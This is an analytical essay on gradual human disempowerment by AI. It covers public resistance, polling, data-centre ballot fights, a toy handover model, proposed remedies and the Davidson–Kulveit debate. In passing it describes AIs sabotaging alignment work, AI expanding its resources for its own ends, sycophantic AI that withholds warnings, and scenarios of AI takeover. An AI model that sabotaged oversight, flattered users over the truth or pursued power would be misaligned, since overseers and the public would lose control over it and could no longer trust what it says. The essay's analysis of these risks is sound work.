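Several social processes could affect whether people push back. One is interpretation, because people respond to what they believe is happening. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Similarly, if a company dismisses workers because of bad management but people think AI is the cause, they will direct their anger at AI.

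Shared anger can turn into organised action. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The direct effects were mostly short-lived, but Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to organise against these professionals.

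Early decisions can also be hard to undo, which social scientists call path dependence. In 1846 the British Parliament chose a standard distance between rails, and most British trains still run on that gauge. An early decision in favour of AI could last as long, but so could a law that requires people to make certain decisions.

Jedlička thinks the European Union's job protections could soften the shock of automation and that China's government could keep tight control over how AI spreads, while the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures.

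The last process is psychological. People who feel someone is taking away a freedom often fight to get it back, a response called reactance. But people also become attached to machines. In one experiment that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security when their mothers were away. Attachment can lead people to campaign for AI. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it to paying customers within days.

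Together, these processes could produce what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", a break in how society behaves because people expect a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms the world, and the social singularity could happen first. To count as one, the public reaction would have to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it, which is more than protests or a delayed product. If enough people believed a forecast of disempowerment, they might prevent it from coming true.

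This is a good argument against treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička gives no probabilities and accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit's group expects that a state with AI-run security forces could contain a revolt. Both sides allow that people may object, but they disagree about whether people will do so early enough for it to work.

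### Worry and use

*Memetic Capture* (2026) doubts that people would notice at all. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed the culture, people might want different things and never feel they had lost anything.

Americans, at least, are worried about AI so far. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Poll results can depend heavily on wording, but *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

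Using AI does not seem to dull people's concern about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Young adults use them most, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. This counts against the idea that people will come to depend on AI without any sense of loss. However, someone who distrusts AI in general can still take its advice about a particular vote.

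Public opinion of AI is more favorable in most other countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that fear of the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries with many daily users. These differences support Jedlička's objection to a uniform rollout. They also mean a backlash in the United States might do little to slow AI elsewhere.

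Worried voters also need somebody to act for them, but in Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but President Trump has resisted because he fears China would gain an advantage.

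It is also often unclear what people who oppose "AI" want to stop. One person may mean a local data centre, and another the software that screens job applications. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that this vagueness helps AI companies, because general alarm makes AI look like a single thing and draws attention away from particular harms. It is more practical to oppose something specific, such as a council's rule about who reads planning objections, because nobody can repeal "AI" as a whole.

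### What resistance has won

The public's clearest victories of 2026 were over data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens rather than elected officials had started more than half of the measures.

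The November elections fit Jedlička's picture of opposing blocs quite well. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that political groups with funding from AI investors and executives spent millions on the elections with little success. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine had all called for a pause in data centre construction.

But these votes did not restore a human role in any court, laboratory, clinic or church. Mahoney describes anger about utility bills, pollution and water. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds a wish for local control. That is closer to a concern about human influence, but it means control over land. A company that can't build in one town can try another. If enough towns refused, computing power would become scarcer and AI more expensive. As a side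 effect, this might slow AI's spread through institutions, but it would not give a hospital more reason to listen to its patients.

Other campaigns have restored human roles. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of the developers or deployers of an AI system. In 2020, England cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had recommended. Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the system "robust", but students protested in the streets, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

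Pi and colleagues explain that such quick wins happen when the harm is immediate, people can trace it to a particular decision, and the institution has an easy alternative. The teachers' grades already existed, so using them took almost no effort.

Removing an AI system doesn't always bring the human staff back. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down a chatbot that had given harmful advice, but it didn't reopen the staffed helpline it had decided to close. Winning in court may not be enough either. Disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets, which the state called a trade secret, arguing that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully introduced it by 2026.

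Campaigns did worst when they concerned harms that had not yet happened and threatened something the institution badly wanted. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, but the companies carried on. This is a problem for the idea of a social singularity, which depends on people acting on what they expect. Some of the Ohio towns that restricted data centres are a partial exception, because no company had yet proposed one there. But they had seen what happened to their neighbours and could put the question to a vote. Because Pi and colleagues chose disputes that attracted publicity, their study can't show how often people win or how many give up early.

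Strikes can protect human roles more directly. Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. They could bargain because the studios still needed them, and they won a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it.

Professionals without that kind of leverage have had mixed results. Utah's medical licensing board couldn't stop the prescription pilot, but the mathematicians who objected to the student "Mathathon" changed what it worked on. The recent state laws that require a clinician to decide whether an insurer may refuse care probably come closest to returning a decision from software to people.

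### Illustration: handing over and taking back

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Let x be the share of an institution's decisions that people have handed over to AI, and x′ the change in that share per year. Suppose that

x′ = ax(1 − x) − rx

The first term represents new handovers. These are slow at first, when there are few examples to copy, and slow again near the end, when few decisions are left to hand over. The second term represents pushback. Each year, people take back a fraction r of AI's decisions.

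If a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, AI's share of decisions is still growing when it reaches half, because people hand over another 7.5% of all decisions a year and take back 5%. At two thirds, people hand over and take back the same amount, 6.7% a year, so the share stays there.

Suppose that people lose the power to push back in proportion to what they hand over, so that r becomes r(1 − x). Once they have handed over two thirds, they take back only 2.2% a year while handing over another 6.7%. The equation simplifies to x′ = (a − r)x(1 − x), and x′ stays positive until x reaches 1, so the handover continues until it is complete.

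The table shows AI's share of decisions in both versions, starting from 5%.

| Years | Constant power to push back | Shrinking power to push back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 28% |
| 20 | 54% | 74% |
| 30 | 65% | 96% |
| 50 | 67% | Over 99% |

After ten years the two versions differ by only three points, a gap nobody could detect in a real institution. The victories of 2026 therefore can't settle the argument, because Kulveit's group could also expect resistance to work at this stage.

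AI's final share of the work depends on how far people's power to push back falls. If people would still have half of their original power after a full handover, AI's share would settle at 80%. If they would have a tenth, it would settle at about 95%. Reactance, the urge to resist a loss of freedom, might also make people push back harder as AI takes over more. If the strength of their pushback doubled by the time of full handover, AI's share would settle at half.

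Strikes would probably be among the first kinds of resistance to weaken, because they rely on other people needing the strikers' work. Voting does not, so the power Ohio residents used when they voted against data centres could last longer. It would still weaken if officials stopped carrying out the results, or if AI shaped what voters wanted.

The model also gives every decision equal weight. People might be content to keep making a third of them if that third included prison sentences and the national budget, but not if it consisted of parking permits.

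### Too fast to respond, or slow enough to adapt

Faster improvement in AI would increase its eventual share even if people kept all their power to push back. In the first version of the model, AI's share settles at 1 − r/a. If r stayed at 0.1 because legislatures worked no faster than before, the share would settle at a third if a were 0.15, but at 97% if AI improved so quickly that a rose to 3.

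The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Paul Christiano, who wrote about "going out with a whimper" in 2019, said in a lecture reported by Forbes Australia in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is right, an abrupt takeover could come before a gradual one had got very far.

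Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, from early 2025, cites an estimate that even gradual disempowerment could take only five to ten years. It also distinguishes the point when people can no longer recover control from the point when they suffer the worst consequences. It quotes one researcher who thought the first could be one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. If there is such a gap, people who wait for serious harm before they resist would be too late.

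Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations change to use it, and they think that change will take decades. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factories little gain in productivity for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Some forecasters also expect the technology itself to take longer. In a November 2026 debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

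Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that AI will be adopted slowly, so its recent mathematical results don't refute them. Their argument seems stronger for institutions that need permission to change. Most federal judges who have tried AI use it only occasionally, and Utah's prescription pilot began with a practitioner authorising every request. The argument seems weaker where people can use AI without redesigning how they work. The share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and believers can start asking it religious questions immediately.

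If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, people might be able to deal with each problem as it appears. This worked for the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the layer is recovering. Only a few companies made the gases, and they could develop substitutes. Governments have dealt much less well with climate change, although it is also slow. Jedlička gives fossil fuels as an example of a technology whose dangers may become clear only after society depends on it.

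The loss of influence seems to resemble climate change, since millions of people benefit from each small handover and no single handover does much damage. Pi and colleagues found that such spread-out harms were harder to contest. But losing influence also weakens people's means of correcting the problem, whereas a warmer climate doesn't stop them from voting for a carbon tax. The extra time that a gradual loss allows helps only if people can tell what they are losing, and they may see few signs of it while an institution still holds elections or hears appeals.

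### Proposed remedies

Kulveit's group suggests many remedies but acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan". Its first proposal is to measure how much influence people have. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried something similar in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared what Americans at different incomes wanted on 1,779 policy questions with what the government then did. After accounting for the wishes of the well-off and of organised interest groups, they found that the average citizen's wishes made almost no difference.

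Critics reply that average and well-off Americans usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way anyway. Either way, a government could repeat the study every few years to see whether the link between public wishes and policy weakens as officials adopt AI. Repeating it would also be a reminder that people's influence was limited to begin with.

Individual institutions could use simpler tests, such as planting mistakes in the drafts that officials check. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do after finding a problem. A legislature could decide that in advance, for example by requiring an office to cut officials' caseload if they miss more than a fifth of the planted mistakes, and to keep it lower until they improve. The office would then have to act on a bad result even if that was inconvenient.

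A second remedy is to reserve certain roles for people. Mowshowitz expects such rules to be expensive and hard to enforce, because countries that ignored them would gain an advantage and many people would agree to front for an AI. He also asks what good human oversight does if the overseers can't follow what is happening and know they may be replaced for slowing things down.

These objections seem strongest for companies and armies. Courts have no faster rivals, and an overseer with secure tenure, such as a federal judge, can work slowly without risking their job. But the rule has to do more than require a person to sign off on decisions. It could limit how many decisions one person may approve in a day and require them to decide some cases without AI, so that they stay in practice. Jedlička's point about path dependence is a reason to pass such rules early, while institutions still employ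 people who can do the work and before companies have built their business around replacing them.

People outside the institution also need to be able to challenge its decisions. The Idaho case lasted so long partly because the state could keep its formula secret. A law could forbid public bodies from relying on any system whose workings they won't disclose to the people it affects. Pi and colleagues recommend that campaigners argue about fair procedure instead of accuracy, since the institution usually knows more about its own software. Schoolteachers in Houston won a settlement this way after their district rated them with a secret formula. Pi and colleagues also advise campaigners to plan for the years after a victory, when an institution may delay or weaken what it promised.

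The third remedy is AI that helps citizens deliberate. In an experiment, the Google DeepMind mediator helped British groups find common ground, and Taiwan has used a simpler system to make policy. In 2015 a group of volunteers and officials there asked the public how the government should regulate the taxi company Uber. Participants voted on one another's short statements, and software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that appealed to more than one group. Supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on several points, including insurance for passengers, and the government used these points in new rules.

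Kulveit's group also suggests AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests and keep up with the AI on the other side. A delegate would save people time, but it could misrepresent them, as writing assistants already do. Demand for delegates may also be low for now. In Labow's poll, only 10% of US adults had used or planned to use AI when deciding whom to vote for.

The Taiwanese participants judged each statement themselves, and the software only sorted their answers. The government was never obliged to follow the results, though, and used the system much less after a few years.

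## Whether ownership and aligned AI would keep people in charge

People may not need AI delegates to argue for them if they own the AI and it does what they ask. Tom Davidson makes this argument against Kulveit's group in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson takes the risks of AI seriously, and also studies how a small group could use it to seize power. He called his post very rough, but Kulveit and another co-author of the original paper replied to it, and the exchange covers some of the weakest points on both sides.

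### Owners, customers and advisers

If AI did all the work and people earned no wages, somebody would still own the data centres, factories and land, and Davidson expects those owners to be people. If AIs earned no wages either, all income would come from property and go to people. Companies might pay AIs, but anyone can make more copies of an AI, so competition would probably push its pay down to the cost of the computing power it runs on, leaving it nothing to save. If AIs did earn more than that, a government could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

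The owners' spending would then determine what the economy produces, including its culture. AI might make nearly all the songs and films, but it would have to make ones that people wanted. Davidson acknowledges that companies profit from human weaknesses, and cites TikTok. He expects this problem to correct itself, because people who get hooked on harmful products will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive.

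He also asks how a state's leaders could lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. A president with aligned AI could ask it where an arms race was heading, and it would tell her truthfully if the race would leave her powerless in ten years. She deals with the same rivals repeatedly, so each can reward the others' restraint, and their AIs could help them find an agreement.

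Davidson thinks that if everybody loses control, misaligned AI is the likely cause. If AI is aligned, he expects power concentration, with a few people still in charge. He accepts that all people could lose influence despite aligned AI, but guesses, without a calculation, that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

He also disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. Human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He thinks leaving big decisions to people in a world of far more capable AI could be like leaving them to a ten-year-old.

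That leaves AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to serve people properly. Davidson doubts that this halfway state would last, because companies would set millions of AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If those AIs were fairly well aligned, each generation would improve the alignment of the next, but badly aligned AIs might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover. Carl Shulman put a similar argument to Paul Christiano in 2019. Davidson allows that the halfway state could persist if the AIs sabotaged nothing but had no interest in helping.

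### Aligned to whom

Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He agrees that gradual disempowerment is not a worry if aligned AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. But he thinks it could still happen under a definition closer to the usual one, in which AI merely does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well.

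Kulveit's main argument is that organisations will have AI that serves the organisation, not the person nominally in charge. If the American government's AI served the government as a whole, officials would end up approving whatever it produced. If it served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why officials who saw their influence slipping wouldn't change the AI's goals, and why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

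Duvenaud suggests a possible answer in a separate discussion, where he imagines a government with a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want its written principles to put world peace first and others want them to favour national interests, so it gets a muddle of both. Factions keep competing to rewrite the principles, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently on the margins. The officials could change the AI's goals, but they can't agree on new ones. This is a believable way for a government to lose direction, though one faction may win, which would make it a case of power concentration after all.

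### What owners can control

Owning part of the economy gives people influence only if they can enforce their claim and tell what is happening to their property. Kulveit pointed out that investors find it hard to buy a share of everything while technology is transforming the economy, and that both property rights and taxes depend on the state. Davidson answered that people could have AI invest for them, and that owners already depend on the state. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf explained that this dependence would matter more because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

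The same person noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. This supports Davidson, because such rules would also keep most AIs from investing. Wealth would still go to people, specifically those with access to the best investments.

In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud gives an example of owners who lost their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening. Industry then created a huge new source of wealth, and they mostly had no part in it. Kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads. Kulveit adds that Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has little say over what it collects or how the government spends the money.

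One commenter pointed out to Kulveit that the kings are a poor example of quiet decline. Charles I tried to overrule Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave up powers knowing what had happened to these two, which seems more like abrupt takeover than gradual decline. The aristocrats fit the argument better, but their wealth and power went to other people, so their decline doesn't show that humans as a whole could lose out this way.

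Duvenaud addresses this problem with a stranger comparison. Some monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and loyal human representatives argue for them. The monkeys can't take much part in the city's economy, while companies bid enormous sums for the land. Even the monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. Davidson would answer that in his economy the monkeys own the city too. The real disagreement is therefore about whether people would keep that ownership, and Davidson complains that the original paper hardly explains how AI would come to own anything.

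People might lose control of the economy even if AI owns nothing on paper. Suppose a retired nurse has shares in a company that AI runs, and the company spends nine tenths of its revenue on computing power. She can't tell whether its customers needed all that computing or whether the AI is expanding for its own sake. When a commenter raised this possibility, Davidson agreed that such spending could shift the economy towards what AIs prefer and that it would escape tax. But aligned AI would not try to expand at her expense, and she could have her own AI read the accounts.

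His argument about culture has a more serious weakness. Whoever produces most of a culture partly determines what customers want. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate on American Twitter. He thinks they affect the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than their owners. Davidson countered that people would own the AIs that produce culture. That is a fair point about who would hold power, but it does little to resolve the problem for people who own no AI.

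### Whether good advice is enough

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that truthful advice from AI is the biggest reason for hope. But he worries that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. Europeans could see the First World War brewing, and some of their efforts to avoid it made it more likely. Everyone in a large company may notice it becoming more bureaucratic each year, but it happens anyway.

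AI could help people make agreements, but it could also help them outmanoeuvre one another. Duvenaud imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might arrange a truce, or they might find clever ways to commit themselves to threats. A state with a weaker diplomat might also refuse a complicated deal for fear of a trap. He thinks the dispute depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and says he isn't certain.

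The main disagreement in a related forum debate was over how much a team would lose by requiring its AI to keep people in charge. Suppose two rival teams of people and AI start out equal. One tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and the other adds the condition that people must stay in charge. To use invented figures, if the condition takes 5% of the second team's resources once, its share of the total falls from 50% to 48.7% and stays there. If the condition keeps the team's annual growth five percentage points lower than its rival's, its share falls to 18% after thirty years.

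Davidson's argument holds only if using aligned AI is a small or temporary competitive disadvantage. That is plausible if alignment is solved, because an aligned AI can compete as hard as any other and let its owners decide afterwards how to use the gains. His opponents expect a lasting disadvantage, because people have to keep checking that each new AI is safe, and a reckless rival can skip the checks. In the comments under Davidson's post, one of the paper's co-authors called this the real objection, since competition could lead people to use misaligned AI even after somebody had worked out how to align it.

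Davidson could fairly call that misalignment. It would still be a slow, unintended loss of influence, and a better alignment method would not prevent it if that method made the AI less competitive. So part of the disagreement is about what to call the danger.

Ordinary people also might not get truthful advice. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that governments won't want AI to help people organise a very effective protest. Governments might keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions". That would protect leaders' influence at the public's expense, as Davidson predicts.

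### Davidson's own version of the argument

Davidson then tried to make the best case he could for gradual disempowerment. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival parts of the world, and hundreds more that adapt their models for customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it is somewhat misaligned, and whoever uses more of it gets ahead. People like to believe that what they are doing is right, so they come to think that AIs are entitled to pursue their own ends, or that nobody needs to worry about the world in 20 years. Most prefer AI that plays down the danger and take warnings as personal attacks.

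A minority keeps its savings invested and insists on truthful AI, but its share shrinks as its rivals grow faster. Eventually, people get a tiny amount of value from AI while more than 99% of what it produces goes to things no human would care about.

He also considered a version in which companies know how to align AI. They could sell truthful AI but don't, because customers prefer to hear that they are right, and company staff come to believe their own advertising. When a catastrophe approaches, even leaders get no warning. There is some evidence that customers have this preference, since Claude's users approved of the conversations most likely to disempower them more often than average.

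Davidson found both versions more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks they are unlikely. AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and he suspects this would carry over to things they can't. Employees would also have strong reasons to want the truth. He adds that cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he doesn't expect them to die in this future. Somebody replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, when they stop working and fall out of touch. Kulveit's group expects roughly the same to happen to nearly everyone.

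### The intelligence curse

Power concentration would still be terrible for most people. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe one way it could happen without anyone planning a coup. They fear that AI revenue will make every state behave like oil-funded rentier states, with less reason to pay for schools or tolerate critics. Davidson accepts this as a real route to power concentration.

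People as a whole could keep receiving all income while the poorer half loses most of its share, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and property the other 40%. The poorer half earns a fifth of the wages but owns only 2.5% of the property, so it receives 13% of all income. If AI eliminates wages, people still receive 100% of the income, as Davidson says, but the poorer half gets only 2.5%. Growth could still make that half richer than before, but companies will have much less reason to care what it wants.

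A government could make up the difference with a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this could turn citizens into full-time activists, since campaigning for a larger payment would be the only way to get ahead. Governments would then have a reason to shut them out of politics. He said that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get.

The oil comparison suggests only a tendency. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, the country had three modern schools and a rebellion in the south. He spent much of the oil money on schools, hospitals and roads. He had good reason to win people over, but a ruler whose AI-run army could put down any rebellion might not bother.

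The bus driver in Utah would have more hope if twelve people ran everything than if nobody did, because the twelve could change their minds or fall out with one another, though he might not care about the difference. The remedies also differ. Laws that keep people in clerical jobs would do little about power concentration. Controlling who may give orders to the most powerful AI and spreading its ownership widely would be more useful.

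### Shares in a court or a church

Davidson's economic argument doesn't transfer easily to law or religion, because modern societies try to stop money from deciding cases or doctrine. Somebody who owns a tenth of every AI company has no vote on a verdict. Before the Revolution, French judges bought and sold their offices, and the philosopher Montesquieu inherited his from an uncle. English landowners could buy the right to choose a parish's priest. Reformers ended most of this trade because they didn't want justice or religion to belong to the rich. If people lose the implicit control over courts that comes from doing the work, their investments won't restore it unless societies bring that trade back.

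Money has more influence over science because it pays for research. That gives owners influence over which questions get answered, but most of it goes to the few who own the strongest models. Medicine comes closest to Davidson's picture, since a clinic that ignores its patients can lose them to another. Owning shares doesn't protect patients in the same way. If the bus driver has shares in his insurer, he gains a fraction of a cent when it refuses to pay for his colonoscopy, far less than the refusal costs him.

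Believers, like customers, can already go elsewhere. But people mostly learn what to want from a religion through religion itself, from parents, teachers and sermons. If AI did most of the teaching, Kulveit's point about culture would still apply, even to a church that gave its members exactly what they asked for.

In all four systems, and particularly in law, truthful advice seems more useful than owning shares. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) considers a person suing a huge company. The company can already afford better lawyers, but both sides depend on human brains, so one clever person can still beat it. If the person has a cheap model and the company has the strongest model with as much computing power as it wants, Kulveit thinks the company would probably win. He says this isn't certain because nobody has a good theory of how AIs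 of unequal ability bargain.

A court could give both sides the same model, but then everyone might miss a mistake in the model. A company would also keep an advantage over its customers because, as Kulveit points out, its AIs can share information and work towards one goal, while a thousand customers' AIs serve people who want different things. He thinks personal AI would help somewhat, but that people also need a state committed to giving them power. Many countries already offer a partial remedy by letting customers with similar complaints sue as a group.

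### A court that gives better rulings

Suppose a county lets an aligned AI decide its civil disputes, including the one between the family with the leaking roof and their builder. The AI applies the laws the legislature passes and favours nobody. It decides a case in a week, compared with fourteen months in the old court. Lawyers who review rulings without knowing who wrote them find that the AI gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, compared with 800 for judges. Rich and poor litigants do equally well, and even people who lose say they got a fair hearing. All of this is plausible, since GPT-5 did better than federal judges at applying a clear rule.

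Anyone who judges institutions by their results will say that the county has lost nothing important. The philosopher Richard Arneson, for example, argues that nobody has a basic right to power over others, and that a system of government is justified if it produces just outcomes. Bringing back the judges would cause 600 more wrong rulings a year. Somebody would have to tell the builder that he wrongly lost $80,000 so that a human could decide his case.

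One reply from people who value self-government draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could turn cruel at any time. On this view, if the county can overrule or dismiss the AI, it has delegated its judging without giving up its freedom. But if nobody is left who could run a court without the AI, the county depends on the AI's good behaviour, however well it has behaved so far.

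John Stuart Mill raised a different objection in 1861 when he asked of life under a perfectly wise and good despot, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He worried that people who never take part in public decisions stop thinking about them. Alexis de Tocqueville had already praised the American jury as a free school in which citizens learn the law by applying it. The AI court would end that education even if its rulings were perfect. But most people never serve on a civil jury, and those called often try to get out of it, so the education may have been less valuable than Tocqueville thought.

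The phrase "better by every measure people accept" is also a problem because people can accept bad measures. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, with one dissent. An AI court installed that year could have applied segregation laws faster and more consistently than any judge, and most white voters would have rated it highly. The human court did no better at the time, but it reversed itself on schools 58 years later, partly because lawyers kept bringing cases and some judges came to see them differently. The county's AI would need to allow that kind of change, and accuracy scores would not show whether it did.

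Someone who cares only about results can accept much of this, because future results could suffer if people lose the ability to correct a court or citizens forget how to judge how well it works. Both sides could therefore agree that the legislature should be able to dismiss the AI, that some people should keep practising as judges, and that the public should review the measures from time to time. These safeguards would also meet Pettit's objection.

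If all these safeguards were in place and the AI's rulings were still better, people who judge a system by its results would give it every case, while followers of Mill would keep some for people. Which cases they kept would matter to them. Few people would feel less free because AI had settled a dispute over a roof, but deciding what counts as cruelty, or how long a thief should spend in prison, is closer to deciding what kind of society to live in.

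Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and the economy, has asked whether a gradual, peaceful loss of human power would be bad at all. He notes that people don't generally regret the decline of the aristocracy. When somebody proposed treating AIs as people too, so that sharing control with them would seem less undesirable, Duvenaud asked, "If so, can I have all your stuff?" He meant that people can learn to approve of any takeover by changing their values to suit the winner. His joke doesn't settle whether AIs could deserve a share of power, but the county doesn't need to settle that either, because it adopted the AI to serve its residents.

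A county could let AI decide disputes about roofs but keep juries for criminal trials. If AI were more accurate than juries in criminal trials too, some defendants would go to prison by mistake because the county valued self-government. Most of the people who benefited from self-government would never stand trial themselves.
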